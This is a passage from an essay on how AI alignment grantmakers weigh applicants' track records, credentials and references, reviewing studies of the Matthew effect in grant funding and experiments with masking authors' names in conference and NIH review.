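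An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), estimates the size of these effects using almost 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the proposal's quality. But committees also judged these applicants more accurately: the correlation between their judgments and the proposals' quality was more than 50% higher. The published version concludes that the benefits of expertise slightly outweigh the harm from bias. If NIH excluded the closely linked reviewers, the average quality of its funded projects would fall by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

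A 3% loss is small enough that a funder might accept it for the sake of fairness. Li's estimate also covers only applicants. In an interview with the association, Li worried that a student who saw a "very clubby" field might never enter it, and the study couldn't count the work such students would have done.

Li's reviewers had cited an applicant's papers but had not necessarily met the applicant. The finding therefore supports showing past work to experts more than it supports relying on friends. A reviewer could cite someone who posts under a persistent pseudonym and judge their next proposal just as well. The nurse with ten pages and no earlier work would get neither the favouritism nor the more accurate assessment.

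### How an early win becomes a record

A track record can be misleading because of the Matthew effect, in which early recognition brings later recognition. Two equally good researchers can end up with different track records because one of them was lucky once. This is hard to test, because better researchers also earn recognition more often.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) estimates the effect of winning a grant by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. The main Dutch science funder ranks applicants who have recently finished a doctorate and gives €250,000 to each one above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have nearly identical scores, so which of them wins is close to chance, and any large difference between them later probably comes from the grant.

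| Later career | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original €250,000. But Bol and colleagues found no corresponding jump in publications or citations, so the grant had improved the winners' CVs without measurably improving their research.

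Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. If the narrow losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their usual rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, still well short of the winners' 26%. Among those who did apply, about 44% of narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25% of narrow losers. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a sign of quality, or the winners may have used the time it gave them to write better proposals. *Up or out?*, by Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel, also compared Dutch applicants around a funding line and found that a grant made a successful scientific career more likely.

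The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and Canada. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of the winners later won another grant, compared with 18% of the losers. They estimate that winning the first grant raised the chance of winning a later one by about 3 percentage points. Earlier winners reapplied more often, but reviewers didn't clearly give them better scores. The researchers could see only applications to the same funder, so they would have missed losers who succeeded elsewhere. On this evidence, the Dutch figures look unusually large, and losers being discouraged from reapplying matters more than reviewers favouring past winners.

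Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found the same combination in Britain, where early awards from the Medical Research Council brought their holders more funding later but made no overall difference to publications or citations. Women who won did receive more citations than women who lost. Among applicants who reached the final stage, publications and citations didn't significantly affect who won, but previous research funding roughly doubled the odds of winning. The study could adjust only for differences it could measure, so earlier funding may partly reflect real differences between applicants that only the panel could see.

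*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reasonably argues that some concentration of money reflects real differences in quality. In the Dutch data, applicants at the top of the ranking went on to receive about €450,000 more than those at the bottom. The gap at the funding line accounts for 40% of that difference, so quality could explain some of the rest.

A past grant is therefore weaker evidence than the work it paid for. If two applicants have posted equally good experiments and one also lists a grant from the LTFF, the grant should count for very little. A grantmaker who gives it much weight is partly copying an earlier decision that may have been nearly random. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders reconsider showing reviewers an applicant's past awards, and that they tell rejected applicants how close they came. The second suggestion would take an alignment fund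 almost no effort. An unknown researcher who averages 2.4 against a threshold of 2.5 should know that applying again is worthwhile.

### Credentials, past work and references

None of these studies compares the three kinds of evidence on the same applicants. Past work has the best support, provided there is a lot of it and the grantmaker looks at the work itself rather than the prizes it won.

Credentials seem to add little once a reviewer can see the work. Li and Agha's last row supports this only indirectly, because it measures how well the scores predicted, not how well a degree did. Nearly all their applicants had a medical degree or a doctorate, so the data can't show what a doctorate is worth. A credential is probably most informative for applicants like the physicist, who have no alignment work to show.

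The evidence is weakest for references. Li's result is about reviewers who know an applicant's papers, not mentors giving private opinions. The MATS finding that references added nothing to reviewers' scores covers only people the fellowship had already screened. References could still be very useful for spotting dishonesty or a habit of abandoning projects, which these studies didn't measure.

### Applicants with no record

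None of these data sets includes anyone like the nurse. Li notes in a 2013 draft that NIH applicants often propose research they have nearly finished, because the agency expects such strong preliminary results. Even the youngest Dutch applicants had doctorates. So the studies can show that a good record is a good sign, but they can't show a funder how bad a sign it is when an applicant has no record.

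How much a track record predicts depends on whether the applicant had a chance to build one. Suppose that 5% of a fund's applicants would do strong work, and that 60% of those people have good public work, compared with 20% of the others. An applicant with no good public work would have a 2.6% chance of being strong, about half the average. Now suppose the applicants all have full-time jobs outside research, and only 10% of the strong ones and 5% of the others have published anything. An applicant with no publications would have a 4.7% chance of being strong, slightly below the 5% average.

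A grantmaker should therefore hold an empty record against a doctoral student who has had four years to build one, but much less against a nurse who works nights. In both cases, strong applicants are still fewer than one in twenty, and the empty record does not help the grantmaker find them. Finding them requires new evidence, such as a work test or a careful reading of the ten pages.

### What became of people alignment funders backed early

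Alignment funders can name people they backed early who did well. These examples are a poor guide because people who fail tend to go unnoticed.

Looking only at people who kept going can badly mislead even careful researchers, as NIH data show. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with 561 who narrowly won one. Among those who kept applying to NIH or winning its grants, 16.1% of the losers' papers over the next five years ranked in the most-cited 5%, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. More of the losers had left, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues removed some of the weaker winners to compensate. They therefore thought the departures couldn't fully explain it, and concluded that the setback had made the losers better scientists. Traag and colleagues found a similar advantage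 among people who had reapplied, but none when they counted everyone who had originally applied. The advantage probably appeared only because losers with highly cited work were more likely to try again.

The evidence from alignment is much weaker than this. In the LTFF's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues highlight some grants they found interesting. One gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for compute for his first technical AI safety project, which tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He published the paper and the benchmark, which is a good result for $1,500. But Clymer was not new to the field. He had already worked in AI safety on communications and on bringing people into the field.

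The fund also supported independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Linch Zhang, the report's main author, believed that Anthropic later hired some of them, and counted this research among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field who saw a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's own work, published at about the same time, was far more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not fully convincing, and admitted not knowing the field well enough to settle it. If the fund couldn't tell afterwards how good the work was, it can't have learned much about whether it had chosen the right people.

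Being hired is also ambiguous evidence of ability. Anthropic may have recognized the researchers' ability, but the grant may also have helped, by paying for the work that got them noticed or by making them look like a safer choice. Dutch applicants who narrowly won grants were more likely to become professors than those who narrowly lost, though their research was not measurably better.

Another highlighted grant paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford. Some managers doubted his proposed research directions but funded him anyway, and four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. This supports funding a person despite doubts about their proposal, but Mukobi already had a perfect grade average from Stanford, so his case isn't evidence about people without credentials.

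Outsiders can't easily find the missing information. In those 11 months, 25 grantees asked the fund to withhold their names from its public reports, and another 13 asked for no public report at all. Sempere's review of 23 earlier grants is still the best evidence because it counted the disappointments, but it didn't compare grantees with rejected applicants. Nobody has shown that alignment researchers without credentials do better or worse than credentialed researchers with the same funding.

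The LTFF's records could provide a better test. Its funding bar rose at the end of 2022, peaked around September 2023 and then fell back to roughly its early 2023 level. Applicants with the same score would therefore have won a grant in some months and been turned down in others. Someone with access to the files could trace both groups, including people who gave up research, and note who had a degree, public work or a trusted reference when they applied. Experts could then rate the applicants' later research without knowing who was funded. With 100 people in each group, the study would reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more.

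## Whether reviewers who know the names choose better work

Researchers with a good track record are more likely to do good work, but grantmakers who can see that record won't necessarily choose better proposals. They might give it too much weight, or react to something else about the applicant. The experiments with the Nobel laureate and the invented papers couldn't show whether names help reviewers choose better work, because they had no separate measure of quality. In two later experiments, at two academic conferences, researchers showed the authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others, then measured quality separately by checking years later how the work had turned out.

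### How much weight a name can bear

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the answer depends on. Suppose a fund has two scores for each application, one for the proposal, s, and one for what the applicant's identity reveals, x, which might cover past work, degrees and employer. Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Their correlations with the true quality of the work are a for s and b for x, both positive.

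Masked reviewers rank applications by s alone, so their ranking has a correlation of a with quality. Reviewers who know the names rank applications by

a × s + w × x

where w is the weight they give to identity. The correlation between this total and true quality is

(a² + wb) / √(a² + w²)

Seeing the names improves the ranking if this is greater than a. Multiplying both sides by the square root and then squaring them gives

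a⁴ + 2a²bw + b²w² > a⁴ + a²w²

The a⁴ terms cancel. Dividing the rest by w, which is positive, leaves

2a²b > w(a² − b²)

If a is no bigger than b, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the names help however much weight reviewers give them. If the proposal is the better guide, the names help only when

w < 2b / (1 − b²/a²)

The best possible weight is w = b, so the limit is always more than twice that. Reviewers can give an applicant's identity double the best weight and still rank applications better than masked reviewers would.

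Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, so the limit is 0.53. The last column of the table shows how good a proposal must be if the applicant's identity score is one standard deviation below average and the proposal is to tie with an average one from an average applicant. This assumes scores follow a bell curve.

| Weight on identity (w) | Correlation with quality | Proposal needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
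| 0 (masked) | 0.40 | 50th percentile |
| 0.2 (best) | 0.45 | 69th percentile |
| 0.53 (limit) | 0.40 | 91st percentile |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 98th percentile |

The correlations differ only a little. If the fund supports the top tenth of applications, the work it funds will be 0.70 standard deviations better than average with masking, 0.78 with the best weight and 0.63 with a weight of 0.8. The last column changes much more. At the limit, the fund chooses exactly as well as it would with masking, but someone with a weak CV needs an outstanding proposal to do as well as an average applicant with an average proposal. Hiding the names would then change who gets funded without lowering the quality of the grants.

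The two scores are probably correlated, because people with good records tend to write better proposals. If so, b should stand for what the identity adds once the reviewer has read the proposal, which will usually be less than what the identity reveals on its own. The model also requires an identity score for everyone, but the nurse's is missing rather than low.

### Four reasons a name can move a score

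In the model, w is a single number, but reviewers can have very different reasons for caring who wrote something. Uchida (2025) distinguishes four in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*. Suppose a professor and a student submit identical plans for testing whether language models hide their abilities, and a grantmaker scores the professor's higher.

Professors with plans like this one may produce better work on average, and the grantmaker may have allowed for the difference correctly. Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination.

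The grantmaker may instead mistakenly expect professors to do much better work than other applicants, when their work is only slightly better or is worse.

A grantmaker might expect equally good work from both people but have other goals for the grant. For example, a funder might want to help whoever would benefit most, just as a conference reviewer might want an entertaining speaker.

Finally, the grantmaker may simply dislike students or be impressed by professors. Uchida calls this animus and groups it with anything else the other three reasons don't explain.

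Masking stops all four at once. It makes the fund's choices worse by preventing accurate inferences, but improves them by keeping reviewers from acting on mistaken beliefs or animus. It also keeps reviewers from pursuing other objectives, and whether that matters depends on what the fund wants. Bergal, for example, set a lower bar for newcomers, which a manager couldn't do without knowing which applicants were newcomers.

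### The Cosyne experiment

Uchida, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested masking at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Researchers apply to present their work by sending a 300-word summary and a two-page description, and reviewers never see the full paper. Cosyne submissions are therefore more like grant applications than the manuscripts in most earlier experiments were.

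In late 2019 Uchida randomly divided the 245 reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and a group that did not. Two reviewers from each group scored each of the 657 submissions from 1 to 10, and Cosyne used all the scores to decide which to accept. The reviewers knew that the conference was using both kinds of review while it moved towards masking, but not that they were in an experiment. Unlike the reviewers at WSDM, they couldn't choose which submissions to review.

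The table shows average scores. The applicant is the person who submitted the work and would present it. University ranks come from a global league table.

| Applicant | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top-20 university | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked university | 5.62 | 5.59 |

When reviewers knew the names, they gave higher scores to senior people and people at top universities, and almost the same scores to everyone else. But in the finance experiment, Inoua's name lowered the paper's score. For a student competing for a limited number of places, a bonus for the other applicants has much the same effect as a penalty.

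Uchida estimates that masking cut the gap between students and non-students by more than 60% and the gap between universities by about 30%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Uchida tested four characteristics. With a correction for the four tests, chance alone would produce a student effect this large about 7% of the time and a university effect this large about 18%.

Cosyne accepted about 60% of submissions that year. If it had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable non-students. With only the masked scores, the gap would have been 1 point. The gap between universities would hardly have changed, falling from 18 points to 17. But if Cosyne had accepted only 30% of submissions, masking would have cut the university gap from 17 points to about 7, because seeing names widened that gap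 most among high-scoring submissions.

Luck probably helped to close the student gap. Switching from named to masked scores would have replaced 30% of the accepted submissions, but Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to ordinary disagreement between reviewers. A different pair of reviewers who saw the names would also have changed much of the list. To remove this noise, Uchida modelled giving every submission the average score of all possible reviewers. In that model, masking narrowed the student gap from 12 points to about 7.

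### Whether masked reviewers chose worse papers

Five years later, Uchida looked up the outcome of each submission. By then, 55% had led to a published paper and 71% had at least one citation. The average across all submissions was about 26 citations.

The two groups of reviewers predicted citations equally well. A submission that either group ranked ten percentile places higher ended up, on average, 2.6 places higher in citations. When Uchida ranked the submissions by the standing of the journals that published them, the figure was 2.2 places for masked reviewers and 1.8 for those who saw names, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

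Uchida also compared the submissions each group would have accepted, and could generally rule out an average loss from masking of more than five citations per paper. Five citations is a fifth of the average but only a tenth of a standard deviation, because a few papers get enormous numbers of citations. About 70% of the accepted submissions would have been accepted under either system, so any difference has to come from the other 30%. An average loss of five citations over the whole list would mean that the papers accepted only under masking averaged about 17 fewer citations than the papers they replaced. The experiment therefore found no sign that masking did harm, but it couldn't rule out moderate harm.

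Uchida checked for the other obvious problems with the comparison. Getting into the conference might bring citations, but papers just above the cutoff did not clearly get more of them than papers just below it. Masked reviewers might have put in less effort, but reviewers who answered a survey reported spending about as long on each submission whether or not they had seen names, and the two groups wrote comments of similar length. Citations may also favour well-known authors regardless of the quality of their work. If so, the test gave an advantage to reviewers who favour the same authors, and masked reviewers matched them despite it.

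Names may have made so little difference because the authors' basic characteristics were weak predictors of citations. Uchida predicted each submission's citation rank from the applicant's student status, university rank and gender, and the gender of the senior researcher in charge. The correlation with the actual rank was about .13, compared with about .26 for the masked scores. Even a reviewer who made perfect use of these characteristics would have raised the masked scores' correlation only to about .28, too small an improvement for this experiment to detect.

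Extra readings added more. The masked and named scores together, from four reviewers instead of two, explained about 10% of the variation. If a fund only has time either to find out where its applicants work or to have more people read their plans, these figures suggest that extra readers are the better use of it.

But a student's past experiments are much more informative than their student status, and Uchida's prediction did not include anyone's past work. Some reviewers who saw a name must have known that person's papers. If this knowledge had helped a lot, their scores should have predicted citations better than the masked scores did. They didn't, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

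### Why the names mattered to reviewers

Uchida returned to Cosyne in late 2024, when the conference was masking all submissions, to find out which of the four reasons explained the gaps. After reviewers finished their masked reviews, the organisers asked them to do two more reviews with the names showing. Reviewers predicted how many citations each submission would have in five years and whether it would be published. They also rated how engaging the talk would be and how much the author and the conference would gain if it were accepted.

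Uchida compared these predictions with what had happened to the 2019 submissions. Uchida used the masked scores as a measure of each submission's content, to compare students and non-students whose work looked equally good to someone who didn't know the authors. The table breaks down the 0.45-point gap between students and non-students among reviewers who saw names in 2019. A minus sign means the factor counted against students.

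| Source of the gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 |
| Accurate inference | +0.08 |
| Mistaken beliefs | −0.13 |
| Other objectives | −0.33 |
| Residual, including animus | +0.10 |

Accurate inferences about students' work would, if anything, have helped the students. Among submissions with similar masked scores, those from students were 8 percentage points more likely to be published and had only about half a citation fewer than the others. Reviewers expected them to have about five fewer. However, the difference between the expected and actual citation gaps was not statistically significant, and the comparison assumes that reviewers in 2024 thought about students the same way reviewers did in 2019.

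The largest factor was other objectives, mainly how engaging the talk would be, and reviewers expected students to be less engaging speakers. A conference can reasonably care about that, but an alignment fund has little reason to unless it is paying for talks. Grantmakers who mark down inexperienced applicants are presumably worried about something else, such as whether the applicant will finish the project.

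The results for universities were less clear. The gap between top-20 and lower-ranked universities was 0.73 points, and the content of the submissions explained more than half a point of it. Neither beliefs about quality nor other objectives explained the rest, which Uchida interprets as consistent with animus, or a simple preference for top universities. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true unexplained gap could be zero, so it is weak evidence that reviewers were prejudiced.

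### A second conference with similar results

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 530 submissions to a 2018 conference on judgement and decision-making. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100 reviewers to see or not see the authors' names, and each submission received at least three blinded and three unblinded reviews.

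Only 40% of one group's highest-rated submissions were also among the other group's highest. The conference had room for 108 talks, so two random lists of that length would have shared about 20%. Pleskac said in *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, that variation between reviewers was by far the strongest effect in the study, whether or not they could see names. An author's chances depended more on who reviewed the submission than on whether those reviewers knew who had written it.

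Both sets of ratings predicted about equally well which submissions would eventually become journal articles and how judges would rate the posters that some of the authors presented. Pleskac and colleagues concluded that showing reviewers the names did not improve their judgement enough to justify the risk of favouring particular people. Uchida found much the same in a different field with different measures of quality, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke.

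Pleskac's team also had people at the conference rate the talks. Neither the review scores nor anything about the authors predicted how good a talk was, how many questions it drew or how many people came. The Cosyne reviewers who marked students down as speakers may therefore have been wrong about talks as well as citations. This evidence is weak because the team could rate only accepted talks, which may have been too similar to tell apart.

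### Who did worse when reviewers couldn't see names

Masking affected students differently at the two conferences. At Cosyne, it helped them relative to everyone else. At the judgement conference, reviewers who saw the names favoured first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists, so masking removed that advantage. Perhaps reviewers there wanted to encourage young researchers, while those at Cosyne worried about the talks they would give. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that masking always helps junior people.

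The effects on women were also mixed. At the judgement conference, male first authors received slightly higher ratings than female first authors under both systems, and the gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden. But masking lowered the ratings of submissions with a high proportion of male co-authors. At Cosyne, masking seemed to narrow the gap between male and female applicants and slightly widen the gap between submissions from labs run by men and labs run by women. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

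Asian first authors gained from masking at the judgement conference. They accounted for 19 of the 108 top-rated submissions when reviewers saw names and 29 when they didn't. Masking also reduced the advantage of submissions with senior co-authors. These results are tentative too. Pleskac's team compared many characteristics, and after a standard correction for the number of comparisons, the differences between the two systems by gender, race and co-authors' seniority are no longer statistically significant.

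At Cosyne, applicants from universities ranked 6th to 20th lost more than those from the top five. Blank had found a similar pattern among economists. Reviewers may recognise good work from the most famous laboratories without seeing the names, while researchers just below that level may benefit from a respected name. But the differences between these narrower bands at Cosyne could be due to chance.

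Women can also receive lower scores than men when reviewers don't know applicants' names. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray studied research proposals that the Gates Foundation reviewed without names between 2008 and 2017. Women still received significantly lower scores, and neither the topics of their proposals nor the characteristics of the reviewers explained the difference. This doesn't show that masking failed, since the women might have scored even lower if reviewers had known who they were.

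Something similar could happen to the nurse. A masked reviewer won't know that she has never worked in a laboratory, but may notice that her ten pages don't read like a researcher's proposal. If the style reflects muddled thinking, the reviewer is right to mark it down. If she has a good idea but has never seen a successful application, masking won't protect her, and a page of advice or a sample proposal would probably help her more.

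### From conference submissions to alignment grants

Alignment grants are much more competitive than Cosyne. UK AISI funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or about 7%, while Cosyne accepted 60% of submissions. Masking had little effect on the university gap at Cosyne's actual acceptance rate, but a large effect when Uchida assumed a rate of 30%. Masking might therefore change an alignment fund's choices more than it changed Cosyne's. It would also matter more for quality, because fewer applications would be sure of funding whether or not reviewers saw the names. A fund therefore can't assume that a bound on citations from Cosyne applies to its own grants.

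Nearly every student who submitted to Cosyne had a more senior co-author, often the head of an established laboratory, and reviewers who saw the student's name also saw the co-author's. More than 97% of submissions had several authors, with an average of about four, and only 0.5% came from students alone. The self-taught experimenter would have no such co-author, so any penalty might be much larger than the one for being a student.

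Reviewers at Cosyne saw only names, while an alignment grantmaker usually has a file with a CV, past work and references. The file contains more that could bias the grantmaker, but it should also be a better guide to quality, so b in the model would be higher. If it were as good a guide as the proposal, the grantmaker would do better to use it than to ignore it, even if they gave it far too much weight. Li found that NIH committees judged applicants more accurately when they knew the applicants' work, which suggests that this kind of knowledge can help. The two conference experiments are good evidence that a bare name adds little, but much weaker evidence about whether a record such as three years of posted experiments would help.

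A grant proposal may also be less informative than a conference submission, since Cosyne authors could already report some results. If that lowers a from 0.4 to 0.2 while b stays at 0.2, any positive weight w on the applicant's identity improves the ranking, with no upper limit. The case for masking is therefore weaker when a fund can learn less from what applicants write.

Citations also show how much other researchers use a piece of work, not whether it makes AI safer, which is what an alignment fund cares about. A method that made dangerous systems more capable might collect hundreds of citations, yet the ARM Fund would want to give it a negative score. A careful demonstration that a popular safety technique doesn't work might get very few. Reviewers who know the applicants could be better than masked reviewers at avoiding harmful work, for example because they know who has been careless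 before, or worse, if they relax when they see a trusted name. Neither experiment can help determine which, because nobody expected a neuroscience talk to be dangerous.

In these experiments, two groups of expert reviewers knew whose work they were judging and got no measurable benefit from it. That doesn't refute the assumption of many alignment grantmakers that they choose better when they know who is applying, but it puts more of the burden of proof on them. The evidence is good enough to justify hiding names, job titles and employers during the first reading. A fund that also ignored applicants' past work entirely would be going well beyond what either conference tested.

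A fund that hides applicants' names in the first reading can still pursue other goals, provided it does so openly. If it wants to bring new people into the field, it could score every plan without names and then apply a lower threshold to newcomers, say 2.5 instead of 3, so that everyone knows the size of the allowance. If each reviewer instead privately adjusts scores based on who the applicant is, one may add half a point for a promising beginner and another may subtract half a point without the fund ever knowing.

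## Whether a proposal can be made anonymous

Taking the name off a proposal may not hide who wrote it. If a researcher has been posting about the same idea on a forum for two years, a grantmaker who reads that forum will probably recognize the author. A fund that wants the first reading to be anonymous can redact identifying details from ordinary applications or ask applicants to write their plans without them, and NIH has tried both.

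### What happened when NIH redacted applications

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 real applications that NIH had already reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists had written 400 of them, nearly 80% of their applications in that period. Another 400, by White scientists, matched the first group on original scores, field, career stage and several other features. The last 400 were chosen at random from about 26,000 applications by White scientists.

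Contract staff removed names, institutions and other clues to the applicants' identities. Six new reviewers then scored each application, three from the original version and three from the redacted one. They worked by mail and never met as a panel. Lower scores are better.

| Applicants | Original version | Redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

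Nakamura and colleagues preregistered the matched comparison as their main test. Redaction cut the gap between those two groups roughly in half, from 0.23 points to 0.12, but the change was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a narrowing of 0.29 points to a widening of 0.05. The experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect twice as large as the one it found, so the result doesn't show that redaction had no effect.

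The matching also went wrong. The two groups had almost identical scores in NIH's original review, yet the White applicants scored better the second time, even with their names showing. The likely reason is regression to the mean. White applicants generally scored better than Black applicants, so to match the scores, the researchers had to pick White applications that had scored worse than the White average. Some of those had probably been unlucky with their first reviewers, so their scores moved back toward that average in the second review.

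In the secondary comparison, with randomly chosen White applicants, redaction narrowed the gap from 0.37 points to 0.16, a statistically significant effect. But the researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and the groups differed in more than race. Only 12% of these White applicants were at an early career stage, compared with 26% of the Black applicants, and more than twice as many of the White applicants were renewing an existing grant. The effect may therefore have more to do with applicants' standing than with their race. That would fit Forscher's experiment, which changed only the names and found little bias.

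In both comparisons, the gap narrowed because White applicants' scores got worse. Black applicants' scores hardly changed on average, but a quarter of their applications scored at least 0.67 points better when redacted, and another quarter scored at least a full point worse. Most of this variation is probably ordinary disagreement between reviewers, and it is much larger than the average effect of redaction.

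In *Blinding peer review*, Taffe (2021) concluded that masking would do little to close NIH's racial gap. Taffe also pointed out that the experiment left out the panel meeting, so it can't show how masking would affect the discussion. At Hubble, names seemed to matter most during the discussion.

### A lost halo or a damaged text

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that one reason White applicants did worse may be that redaction removed a halo effect favouring well-known scientists at prestigious universities, who are disproportionately White.

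Or redaction may have damaged the applications, because applicants had written them for readers who would know who the applicants were. A leading expert in a technique might have skipped the details of how to use it, expecting their name to reassure reviewers. Once staff had deleted the name, reviewers would have seen only that the details were missing. About 28% of the reviewers who read redacted versions disagreed that anonymised applications could get a fair and competent review.

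A funder would want to know which explanation is right. If masking removes a halo effect, it permanently removes an undeserved advantage. If the effect came from damaged text, it would fade as applicants learned to write more explicitly.

The data slightly favour the halo explanation. Reviewers also rated how well organised each application was and whether it let them reach informed conclusions. If redaction had mainly made established scientists' applications harder to judge, adjusting for those ratings should have shrunk the effect, but it didn't in the secondary analysis. This evidence is weak because the ratings were rough and the adjustment also included reviewers' guesses about the applicant.

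An alignment fund could better measure how names and CVs affect scores by asking every applicant to write a proposal without names, then giving a random half of the readers the applicant's name and CV as well. No one would be reading a redacted text, so any difference in scores would come from the added information.

### How often reviewers recognise the author

Reviewers of the redacted NIH applications correctly named the applicant or research group 22% of the time. They identified 27% of the randomly selected White applicants and 19% of the Black applicants, as one would expect if established scientists are easier to recognise.

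Academic conferences that hide authors' names have had similar results. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author if they thought they could.

| Review | Reviews that named an author correctly | Guesses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, redacted applications | 22% | 78% |
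| ASE 2016 (software engineering) | 10% | 72% |
| PLDI 2016 (programming languages) | 19% | 74% |
| OOPSLA 2016 (programming) | 26% | 85% |

Some reviewers may have kept their suspicions to themselves, so the true rates could be higher. Le Goues and colleagues also helped run these conferences and supported masking. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally not significantly more accurate. Committee members were sometimes wrong even when they were sure that a colleague had written a paper.

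At ASE, reviewers most often based their guesses about authorship on the paper's topic, which they cited 75 times, compared with 31 times for references to earlier work, data or code. A fund can tell applicants not to mention their earlier work, but a proposal has to state its topic.

At PLDI, the committee accepted 22% of the papers for which a reviewer had guessed an author correctly, 25% of those for which every guess was wrong, and 7% of those for which nobody guessed. To explain why papers with guesses did better, Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers who like a paper tend to attribute it to somebody they know. A newcomer with an excellent plan might even benefit from being mistaken for someone the reviewers know.

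The more people read a proposal, the more likely one of them is to recognise its author. At OOPSLA, half the papers had at least one reviewer who correctly guessed an author. One remark in a meeting could then reveal the author to everyone, so a fund should collect its managers' scores before they discuss the proposal.

### Asking applicants to write without names

For the 2021 round of its Transformative Research Award, which supports unusually risky projects, NIH asked applicants to anonymize their own proposals. *Assessment of an NIH Anonymized Review Process* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the people involved. A board of senior scientists first read a short statement of each project's aims. Specialists then reviewed the more promising plans, and the board gave preliminary scores before seeing the names. Unlike Hubble's panels, the board could still raise a score after seeing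 them.

None of the board members who answered the survey said they could identify an applicant, but 19% of the specialists did. Together, the specialists recognised at least 15 of 54 applications. These figures are self-reported, so some of the identifications may have been wrong. The 19% is close to the 22% for redacted applications, so writing an application without names doesn't seem to hide applicants from experts in their subject much better than redacting it does.

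When applicants write without names, the text stays intact and the funder only has to check that they followed the rules. NIH found violations in 11 of 176 applications at the first check and 5 of 56 at the second. Redaction takes much more work. In the earlier experiment, staff needed 2 to 8 hours to redact each application and another 2 to 4 hours to check it. At that rate, redacting and checking the LTFF's 878 applications would have taken 3,500 to 10,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two to five people. Coefficient's 300-word expressions of interest would take minutes each, and a language model could probably do much of the work on longer applications, but it could not restore the context that redaction removes.

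Applicants have to do more work to make a proposal anonymous. Almost all the applicants surveyed had trouble hiding their identity while showing that they could carry out the project, and they wanted more examples of acceptable wording. Most reviewers thought they had enough information, but would have liked to know more about applicants' experience and resources.

About a quarter of the applicants surveyed said that masking had affected their decision to apply, mostly because they expected a fairer review. That is encouraging for a fund that wants to attract unknown applicants. However, the institutions did not become more diverse, and NIH made too few awards that year to show much about who benefits. NIH (2026) kept the three-stage review in its latest call for the award, but its instructions for applicants and reviewers no longer mention anonymity.

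For an alignment fund, asking for an anonymous plan seems clearly better than redacting an ordinary one. The self-taught experimenter could write "an earlier experiment found this effect in two small models" and describe the method, whereas redaction would leave a gap in the sentence. The choice would matter little for the nurse, whose application has no credentials or earlier work and so has little to redact.

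### Why alignment proposals are easy to recognise

Alignment researchers often post their ideas publicly before anyone funds them, and their proposals tend to continue those posts. When Alex Turner applied in 2019, for example, Habryka had already followed his work on LessWrong and could probably have guessed who wrote an unsigned proposal about impact measures. The LTFF's managers would have had similar clues to the identities of many of that round's other applicants.

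Machine learning conferences have a similar problem, because authors post papers online before reviewers see them. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) ran anonymous surveys at two conferences in 2021, and more than a third of the reviewers who answered said they had searched the internet for a paper they were reviewing. At the larger conference, about 11% of likely readers had already seen a given preprint from a top-ten institution, compared with 7% for other preprints, so work from well-known institutions was slightly more likely to be recognised.

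It is less clear whether being recognised this way helps. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) examined another machine learning conference and found that papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell that were already online did better than their review scores predicted. Papers from universities outside the top ten got no clear benefit from being online, but neither did papers from the rest of the top ten, so the result for those three may be a fluke.

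A fund can forbid its managers to search for who wrote a proposal, but they may still recognize it from a post they have already read. Discouraging applicants from posting would also be a mistake, since public work is the best evidence someone without credentials can offer.

### What language models can recognise

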